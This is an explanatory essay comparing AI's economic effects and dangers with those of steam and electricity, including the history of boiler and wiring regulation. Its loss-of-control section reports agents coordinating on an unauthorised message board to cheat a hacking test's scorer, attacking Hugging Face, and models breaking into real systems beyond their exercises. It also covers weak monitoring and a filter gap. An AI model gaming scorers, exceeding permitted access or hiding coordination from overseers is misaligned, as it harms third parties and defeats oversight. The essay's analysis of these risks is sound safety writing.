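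Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to an obstacle without asking whether it could be reduced. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials quicker, perhaps by allowing some effects to be tested in computer simulations. If so, the delay depends partly on policy, and its length cannot be predicted from the history of electricity.

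Kapoor and his colleagues also fault many of the AI industry's critics for assuming, as many chief executives do, that capability alone determines how AI affects society. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing capability growth, whereas Kapoor and his colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Resilience is a reasonable priority for gradual or repairable harms, but it offers less protection against irreversible mistakes.

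### Is electricity the right comparison?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed. It considers them probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, from which we can infer little about the technology they are adopting, and that a change can take fifty years and still be unlike anything before it.

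On this view, AI differs in kind from electricity because it can do some of the thinking. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, but people still did all the thinking. Workers displaced by machines could usually move to jobs that needed a human mind, but they may not be able to if AI and robots can do those jobs too. The author holds the claim about jobs only weakly, since people may keep paying for things because a human made them.

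The essay's main historical example is chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted human-computer teams and argued for years that they were stronger than any computer alone. By about 2013, the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will not, in any useful sense, be more intelligent than people working with AI. The essay predicts that this claim will fail as Kasparov's did.

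Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this argument. They accept the point about chess, where speed of calculation matters so much, but they think people already perform close to the best possible level in many other fields, because the events themselves are partly random. For example, no intelligence can predict the toss of a fair coin. The reply cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stuck at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good counterexample for proteins, where the limit had been a human one, but it does not show that elections or wars are equally predictable. Computers can also check answers in chess and protein structure prediction, and Kapoor and his colleagues would expect AI to do best in fields where that is possible.

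The reply is more persuasive on control. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption supports their forecast of when AI will change the economy, but it gives much weaker support to their claim that people can keep AI under control without technical breakthroughs. The companies building AI are less confident about control. OpenAI wrote in September that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

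### Forecasts against results

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had himself forecast rapid progress, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months would have done well.

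Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, but writes that it seems to have done so in September 2026.

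Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them concern mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, offers a somewhat different test because it predicted a sequence of events, ending with AI that far surpasses people. In February 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but by much less than most of its critics would have guessed.

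The economic forecasts were partly right. Most forecasters had expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. But they underestimated its use and sales. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most had expected 4%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Todd's results are therefore strong evidence against the view that AI methods would stall, but they are compatible with the view that better methods take a long time to affect the economy.

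### What the economic figures can settle

Figures for 2026 show that AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

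Judging by these numbers, AI's effect on the American economy so far could be as large as steam's, but not as large as electricity's in the 1920s. If AI assists 5.7% of work and makes that work a quarter more productive, output per hour rises by about 1.4%. Spread over the three years after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that is nearly half a percentage point a year, slightly more than steam contributed at its peak. The calculation is generous, because people who finish a task early do not always produce more, but the ordinary ups and downs of productivity could easily hide an effect of that size.

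McKinsey's figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts the companies that notice any effect at all. It would stay flat whether those companies were gaining much more each year or almost nothing. Faster productivity growth in many industries at once, like the surge that followed the redesign of American factories, would be a better sign.

AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. Very few American homes had electric light almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, whereas one in six American employees was using AI every day within four years of ChatGPT's release. But computers, phones and the internet were already in place when AI arrived, so a company can start using it in an afternoon. Reorganizing the company's work around AI may still take as long as it took to rebuild factories around electricity.

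Steam and electricity were also slow to raise productivity, so four years of weak economic results from AI are compatible with a very large effect later. The weak results are not evidence that such an effect is coming, because many inventions that disappoint people at first never do better.

These surveys are also of little help in predicting how fast the technology itself will improve. Most offices could keep using AI for little more than emails while a few frontier developers automated a large part of their own research. The companies' own measurements are more useful for detecting that. If Google's capability index began to climb more steeply without a matching rise in computing power, that would be much better evidence of recursive self-improvement than surveys of office workers.

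## The benefits and dangers of a technology with so many uses

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same capability can serve peaceful and harmful ends. The two uses are often identical until the last step. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same work for a company that wants to repair them as for a thief who wants to break in. If it finds a flaw in software that runs on a million computers, the software's maker may write a repair within days, but owners take weeks to install it, and until they do, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it. The ability to find flaws therefore helps defenders most if they have it before attackers do and act quickly.

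An agent's ability to finish long tasks is also dual-use. An agent that gives up after ten minutes can't do much research or much damage. One that works for days and tries another route whenever something blocks it is far more useful, but it will be just as persistent in pursuing the wrong goal. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of a system that writes better code and might therefore also write code to copy itself. Developers cannot simply leave such skills out, because customers pay for them.

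### Benefits so far

Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI. The researchers recruited people through online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these may have over-represented heavy users. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's work, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them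 checking is left with just over five.

The hours saved do not automatically lead to discoveries, because the stages of research that AI has not sped up still limit overall progress. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk.

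In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is not very surprising because they had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

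AI has done more where a computer can check the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first repaired bugs it had found. Earlier, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input of the kind it describes. One of the new proofs rules out memory crashes in a class of test programs on any input up to a set size. The proofs cover only the properties somebody chose to state, but they leave attackers fewer flaws to find.

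Amodei, whose company sells AI, forecasts much larger benefits for medicine and economic growth. The survey gives a reason to doubt his timetable for curing most major diseases, since new drugs must still go through the laboratory experiments that AI has done least to speed up.

### The cost of delay

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who proposes to slow AI down has to consider the people like him who might die waiting for a cure. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 500,000 lives a year, a one-year delay means that 500,000 people die who would have lived.

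Delay also costs income. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if AI would eventually raise output by 10%, delaying that gain by a year would lose more than $10 trillion. Some of the loss would fall on very poor people, and higher incomes can prevent some of their children from dying.

However, slowing AI by a year would not delay every benefit by a year. Scientists who already have more hypotheses than they can test could spend the year testing them. The delay would matter most for problems that current models cannot help with at all.

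The harm from delaying AI can be roughly compared with the danger of catastrophe by counting the years of AI's benefits each would lose. If a year's delay loses one year of benefits and a permanent catastrophe would lose a hundred, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If the disaster would only set society back five years, the delay would have to lower its chance by more than 20 points. This calculation leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill, which makes delay look worse than it should. It also assumes that developers would use the time to make AI safer. If they didn't, the delay would postpone AI's benefits and do little good.

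### Misuse

Grey and Segerie sort the risks of AI by cause. People may misuse AI, the systems may be misaligned, or AI may harm society through its effects on the economy and politics even if every system works as intended. War between states could involve all three causes.

Misuse is a danger because a model can give people who want to do harm the skill they lack. Very few people have both the training to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. A model that gives expert help increases the number of people with the skill, and so probably the number with both. Grey and Segerie suggest that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts.

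Developers study this danger with "uplift" trials, which compare how well people do on relevant tasks with and without a model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Amodei telling a critic that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The company is reporting on its own vigilance, and some of the potential attempts may have been harmless curiosity. But Amodei was explaining Anthropic's strong biological safeguards, which he says are very costly to it commercially, so the company has some reason not to exaggerate the threat.

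Safeguards against misuse have had gaps. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of the past risk from known types of weapon. The case shows that a developer can believe for most of a year that a safeguard is working when part of it isn't, though it does not mean that anybody got dangerous help through the gap.

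The need for laboratory work, which slows scientists down, probably also offers some protection against biological attacks. An attacker with written instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck, because they can take place entirely on computers. AI seems likely to cause serious harm through cyberattacks first, although the worst biological attack would kill far more people.

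### Loss of control

Even if nobody has bad intentions, people can begin to lose control of AI when they give a misaligned agent tools and access to other systems. If the agent is capable enough, it may do great damage before they stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that the catastrophe would be permanent only if the harm also spread and attempts to intervene and recover failed. They warn against treating evidence for one step as evidence for the whole path.

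The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California has since sued OpenAI, is strong evidence for the early steps. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which assesses the dangers of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

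OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in isolated computing environments. Greenblatt's summary (2026), published under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of messages at more than 70,000. In the agents' written reasoning, the motive investigators found most often for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

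The agents were in a hacking test, which explains why they had the skill to hack and perhaps the inclination. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not want them to corrupt its test. They pursued a high score by means their developer would have forbidden. Their persistence, which would have been valuable on a legitimate task, kept the effort going for days.

The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, because people can then learn what an agent is doing by reading its reasoning. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so honest reasoning is of little use unless somebody reads it and acts. Greenblatt notes that the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and nearly all its data came from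 a single week.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

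Anthropic also found four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to break into anything, so the British result, about one run in five, is a better guide to what Mythos 5 does when it has a hacking task, an internet connection and no cyber safeguards.

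Mowshowitz quotes a critic's list of complaints against Anthropic, including a letter to Congress that described incidents of this kind as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic was right to back away from the letter later, because the faulty set-up explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

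None of these incidents did great damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the threshold California's law sets for a catastrophe. That would still fall well short of what Grey and Segerie call "catastrophic", which is harm to about a tenth of the world's population. Amodei's dates are a guess, and the later steps, in which people fail to stop the harm and then fail to recover, remain hypothetical.

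Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines how close current models come to this. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It also argued that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it was wrong about some of this.

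Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but let through some harsh criticism, which makes the review more credible.

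METR's explanation for the low risk is worrying because it relies on the models' limited capability rather than on good safeguards. Good safeguards might have kept working for somewhat better models, but the protection from limited capability disappears as models improve, and every frontier developer is trying to improve them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and again found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. If so, capability may grow faster, leaving less time to build good safeguards.

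### Concentration of wealth and power

AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still be dangerous if very few people owned it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues that fear of AI escaping human control has distracted people from asking who controls AI's controllers. He explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

On the path Carvalho describes, advanced AI continues to need enormous investment and secret knowledge, so only a few companies can supply it. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt these companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use their advantage to buy businesses in other industries, such as energy and logistics. They also become partners of the state for security reasons. Eventually a handful of organisations control a technology that most businesses need, and they can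 punish a firm, or even a country, by cutting off its access.

Carvalho then asks why the owners would go on sharing their wealth. Through most of history the powerful have needed people as workers and soldiers. Industrial workers could strike, and he thinks governments built the welfare state partly to head off socialist revolution. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, a strike would threaten nobody, and the owners would have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Steam differed in an important way, because the factories that ruined the hand-loom weavers still needed workers.

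He also argues that even if no one is greedy, people may stop learning difficult skills because they expect AI to do the work better, which would make them easier to replace. Economists often assume that displaced workers will move to tasks where people keep an advantage, but this would be harder if people had let their abilities decline.

Carvalho is describing a scenario, and the economy is still very far from it. In July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than a thousandth of world output. Governments that still depend on voters can tax AI companies, regulate them or break them up, and the scenario would happen only if they failed to do so for years. Carvalho would presumably reply that they will be too anxious about growth and foreign rivals to try. He does not claim that the outcome is likely, and he says the first part of it depends on how hard it is for other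 companies to catch up with the leaders.

### Would one careful developer be safe?

Grey and Segerie treat competition as something that makes each of AI's risks more likely and more severe, not as a separate cause. Imagining a single careful developer with no rivals helps show how much risk competition adds.

Without competition, misalignment would still exist, rewards would still be imperfect, and a careful developer's partner could still connect a test to the internet by mistake. Some of these problems might happen less often if developers had more time for checking. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He has since agreed to join METR, so he may be inclined to favor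 outside scrutiny, but he also worked on safety inside one of the companies.

The more important difference, which relates to METR's finding about limited capability, is that a developer without rivals could stop while its models were still too weak to do great harm and wait until its safeguards had improved. If a developer with rivals stopped, those rivals would keep building more capable models. Loss of control can happen without competition, but competition makes it much harder to wait until the danger is better understood.

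Misuse would also be possible with a single developer, since criminals could look for gaps in its filters or try to steal its models. But the developer could restrict sales of its most dangerous capabilities to customers it had vetted. With several developers, someone the most careful company turns away can go to the least careful one, so the public's protection depends on the weakest filter.

A single dominant developer would itself be a danger because it would concentrate power. Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical remedy, because customers who can switch to another supplier are harder to threaten. In his scenario, however, rivalry between states adds to the concentration, because it is one reason governments protect their leading companies. Merging all the frontier developers into one might ease the pressure to hurry, but it would also create the monopoly that Carvalho fears.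 If several developers agreed on how thoroughly to test their models, they could relieve some of that pressure while still leaving customers a choice.

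## What the history of steam and electricity shows about danger

Rival companies hurried to sell dangerous technologies long before AI. Steam boilers and electric wires killed people while their makers competed for customers, and both later became much safer. How well this history applies to AI depends on how similar the technologies are in the ways that matter for safety.

To argue from analogy is to infer that two things alike in some ways are also alike in another. The inference is good only if the known similarities produce the inferred one. If a drug has cured one patient, a doctor can expect it to help another patient with the same infection, but not one who only has the same surname.

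Like steam and electricity, AI can be used in much of the economy. This similarity supports a forecast of wide economic effects, because a widely used technology can raise output in many industries, but it does not by itself support a forecast of catastrophe. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city despite having hardly any uses, and electric motors pose no such danger even though they run in almost every building. Comparing the dangers of these technologies requires looking at other features, such as how much harm a single failure can do and whether the people in charge have the knowledge and the incentive to prevent it.

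### Exploding steamboats

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but it strained the boiler more, and Watt refused to build such engines because he expected them to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built them. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s that appears in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She quotes two historians who point out that Watt could not have prevented high-pressure engines by refusing to build them, because many less skilled engineers were willing to take the risk. Some people have suspected Watt of protecting his own business,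 though *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) adds that the danger was real.

High-pressure engines became common on the rivers of the American West, where fuel was plentiful and skilled engineers were scarce. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the Washington in Ohio on 9 June 1816. By 1848, according to the Commissioner of Patents, 233 explosions had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter later estimated the deaths at about 3,270.

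Racing is the best-known cause of steamboat boiler explosions. The first boat to reach a landing had its pick of the cargo and passengers, so captains would order their engineers to tie down the safety valve, which lets steam out before the pressure gets too high, according to Howard Steamboat Museum's *For Profit and Glory*. Most early races were probably unplanned, with two boats going the same way speeding up to reach the next customers first, according to *Steamboat Racing and Boiler Explosions*. Owners also competed on their boats' reputation for speed, and much less on safety, a historian says in BackStory's *That Lawless Stream*.

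The steamboat Moselle had the best reputation of all. White (2019) writes in *Blood and Steam* that another boat had recently almost matched its speed and that the Moselle's captain wanted to stay ahead. On 25 April 1838, near Cincinnati, onlookers thought its steam pressure was unusually high, and one man got off in protest. Then all four boilers exploded. White counts 81 dead, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that only 117 of more than 300 passengers survived.

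Congress had known for years that steamboat boilers could explode. In 1824, after an explosion in New York Harbor killed 13 people, the House discussed banning high-pressure engines but did nothing. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. The institute recommended inspections and minimum standards in 1836. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House refused to act until the Moselle disaster that April.

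The law that Congress passed in July 1838 was weak. It required inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should look for, and inspectors' income came from the $5 fees that boat owners paid. In the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law in 1852, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new law set up a federal inspection service whose inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and order repairs. The law required every boat to have a safety valve in a locked case, which a panel in Philadelphia had proposed 35 years earlier, in 1817.

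### How much of the danger came from competition

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke treated steamboat boiler explosions as the failure of an unregulated industry, which increasingly enlightened laws then corrected. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) tested that account by comparing the number of explosions with the amount of travel. Passengers and crew travelled about 36 times as many miles on the western rivers in 1851 as in 1825. By the paper's figures, explosions per million miles travelled fell about 80%, from an average of 0.044 in the late 1820s to 0.009 in the five years before the 1852 law. Deaths still rose, from about 90 in the first five years to about 820 in the last five, because travel grew faster than the risk per mile fell.

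Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect but the 1852 law had a large one. Between 1853 and 1860, there were about 63% fewer explosions per mile than they would have expected from the earlier trend. Better pumps and gauges, which came into wide use at about the same time, may explain some of that drop.

They also call racing a "debatable" cause, since explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. Crews kept the fires burning during stops so they wouldn't have to build up steam again, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. This makes the racing captains less to blame, but competition still contributed, because the crews were saving time to keep up with other boats. The figures also cover only boiler explosions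 on the western rivers, so they leave out disasters such as the 1852 fire on the Henry Clay, which killed 80 people and which InsideHook's *Revisiting the Thrilling, Life-Threatening Heyday of Steamboat Racing* includes in the history of racing.

Some explosions had little to do with hurry. In 1830 the steamer Caledonia blew up while heavily loaded and under ordinary steam pressure. US Deadly Events' *1830 — Apr 18, steamer Caledonia boiler explosion* quotes the Commissioner of Patents, who attributed the explosion to an original defect in a boiler. But competition on price can produce defects too. Electric Scotland's account of the British engineer William Fairbairn describes steam engines in Lancashire and Yorkshire that sold too cheaply for their makers to take all possible care.

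The owners' behaviour is further evidence. Many of them wanted the government to license engineers, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that they may have been in a "prisoners' dilemma". Each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer, even if all of them would have preferred a rule against it.

Competition probably made steamboats more dangerous than they had to be, but ignorance and bad iron may have mattered just as much. The boats also became safer per mile despite the competition, which is evidence against the claim that competition always reduces safety.

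Congress took 36 years from the first deadly steamboat explosion to pass an effective law, and it acted only after spectacular disasters. By the late 1840s, the danger from boilers per mile of steamboat travel was roughly the same as the danger per mile of car travel for much of the twentieth century, but people react less strongly to a figure like that than to a burning wreck. White thinks that fear of sudden, random death produced the law, and that Americans had not otherwise changed their minds about regulation. If so, a danger that causes no visible accidents may get no rules at all.

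The 1852 law had gaps. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a revolt by engineers against Evans's safety guard, a device that the Treasury introduced under the law and that they had to use. In 1865 the Sultana exploded while carrying more than six times its proper number of passengers, and Design World gives estimates of 1,500 to over 1,800 dead. Congress had also left factories and locomotives out of the law. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards since the late 1800s.

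### Edison, Westinghouse and the wires

Electricity companies had to choose between low and high voltage, much as steam engine builders had to choose between low and high pressure, and again the more dangerous option was cheaper. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, at a low voltage. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can easily raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for use. Raising the voltage saves power because a wire then needs less current to deliver the same amount, and the power it wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the wire needs a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much power. Edison's stations could supply customers only within about a mile, while Westinghouse's could reach much further.

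In New York, telegraph, telephone and lighting companies had strung a tangle of wires over the streets. In the spring of 1888 a boy died after touching a loose telegraph wire that was in contact with a lighting cable. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, touched a wire that should have been harmless, and his body hung burning above a crowd for most of an hour. These accidents killed one or two people at a time, far fewer than boiler explosions did, but they happened in the middle of the country's largest city, and newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Wire Slaughter".

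Edison used the deaths against his rival. He wanted to prohibit alternating current and wrote that such currents "are as unnecessary as they are dangerous." But high-voltage wires can kill with either current, and some street lighting ran on high-voltage direct current. Better insulation and burial would have made both safer, yet Edison argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths indoors. Gas companies, which were losing customers to electric light, also encouraged the panic. Rivals have good reason to expose each other's dangers, which can help the public, but they have as much reason to exaggerate them or propose the wrong remedy. This also calls for caution when an AI company warns about AI and asks for rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

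The lighting companies went to court to stop the city from removing their wires. When the city finally began to cut them down, it switched off so much of the system that most New Yorkers were using candles and gas for light when 1890 began. Edison lost the larger argument over alternating current, and in 1892 his company merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which sold it.

Elihu Thomson, an engineer at the company that later merged with Edison's, also thought high voltage was dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that the company with the best ones would have an advantage over its competitors. Leveson considers this more practical than trying to keep a useful technology off the market, as Watt and Edison did. This approach works best when customers can tell which product is safer, but few householders could judge the wiring behind their walls.

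Insurers could judge the quality of wiring, and they acted early because they paid for the fires. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for electrical installation in 1881, eight years before Feeks died, and charged less to insure buildings that followed them. Suppose insurance cost $100 a year for a badly wired building and $70 for a well-wired one. An owner who spent an extra $20 a year on good wiring would still save $10. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other experts agreed on a national electrical code, and in 1898 Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body, published a list of approved fittings.

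Some people blamed Britain's strict safety rules for the slow spread of electricity there, since the rules required more insulation than necessary. British engineers replied that accidents in the United States were so common as to be "part and parcel of the system".

### Where AI differs

Boiler explosions killed at most a few hundred people each, except on the Sultana, where nearly two thousand died, and survivors could examine the wreckage. American steamboats exploded about seven times a year between 1816 and 1848, which gave engineers many failures to learn from. The Franklin Institute also deliberately blew up boilers in a quarry. AI's failures so far have also been limited, and developers can learn from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. But the comparison fails for a disaster from which nobody could recover. Insurance would fail too, because no insurer could price such a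 loss or survive to pay for it.

Small failures are useful warnings only if they have the same causes as large ones. Small and large boilers burst for much the same reasons. The faults in today's AI agents may also be the ones that would make a more capable agent dangerous. But a more capable agent could also fail in ways that a weak one cannot, such as by hiding a plan from the people who read its reasoning.

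Two boilers of the same design rusted differently and had different engineers, so they rarely burst on the same day unless they were on the same boat. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they all share any flaw. Using several different systems as a check may help less than it seems. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will fail together only once in ten thousand times if their failures are independent. Leveson describes how makers of airliners relied on this reasoning when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and had the computer follow the majority. Experiments then cast doubt on the assumption that the versions failed independently.

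AI agents also differ from boilers in that they pursue goals. Steam bursts through the weakest part of a boiler, and an engineer can fix that weakness by strengthening the metal there. An agent may look for a way around the fix. On a steamboat, a person had to tie down the safety valve, whereas OpenAI's agents set out to tamper with their scorer without being asked.

By the end of the 1830s the western steamboat engine had reached its mature form, and Langlois and colleagues think this stability helped craftsmen make steady small improvements, such as stronger boiler heads and pumps that kept working at the dock. AI models change much faster, and unlike boilers, AI helps to build its successors. A safeguard that works on this year's model may not be tested by many failures before the next model arrives.

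The last difference is how well people understood the machine, and at first they understood boilers badly. Designers added safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler got too hot, but explosions kept increasing, partly because nobody knew what was happening inside the boilers. The Franklin Institute disproved several popular theories, including one that water in a hot boiler broke down into oxygen and explosive hydrogen. Its report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and most engineers on the rivers never saw it. A government report in 1849, with a printing of 10,000, spread the findings much further.

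Knowledge of AI may catch up in the same way, perhaps faster if AI speeds up the research, but AI, unlike the physics of steam, is changing while people study it. Steamboats became safer per mile while most of their engineers still misunderstood the explosions. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that people can make a machine safer without a complete theory of it, as long as they survive the trial and error.

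Leveson drew advice for software from the history of steam, but only part of it suits AI. She recommended programs simple enough to check, such as a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code. Frontier developers cannot follow that advice, because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. Her warning against relying on software alone for safety applies better. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware safety locks because they trusted its software. They put the locks back only after seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

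### One history, opposite conclusions

People have used the comparison both to calm fears about AI and to raise them. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that society managed the dangers of earlier technologies through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements" and can manage AI's the same way. It also argues that AI is unlikely to match even electricity and that there is no case for stringent regulation.

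This is a reasonable inference if AI develops gradually and its failures stay small. But the 1852 law was stringent for its time, and it worked much better than the mild law of 1838. The refinements also came after thousands of deaths. And the historical record would look reassuring in any case, because it can include only technologies that civilisation survived.

Henshall used the comparison to warn that AI could destroy as well as transform. In a column that the Taipei Times carried in 2024, Parmy Olson rejected the comparison as too optimistic. She argued that steam mostly changed physical work, while AI also affects decisions, creativity and relationships. She also said that no sane person ever worried that a steam engine would go rogue and destroy civilisation, and that steam's harm to workers is now a distant memory.

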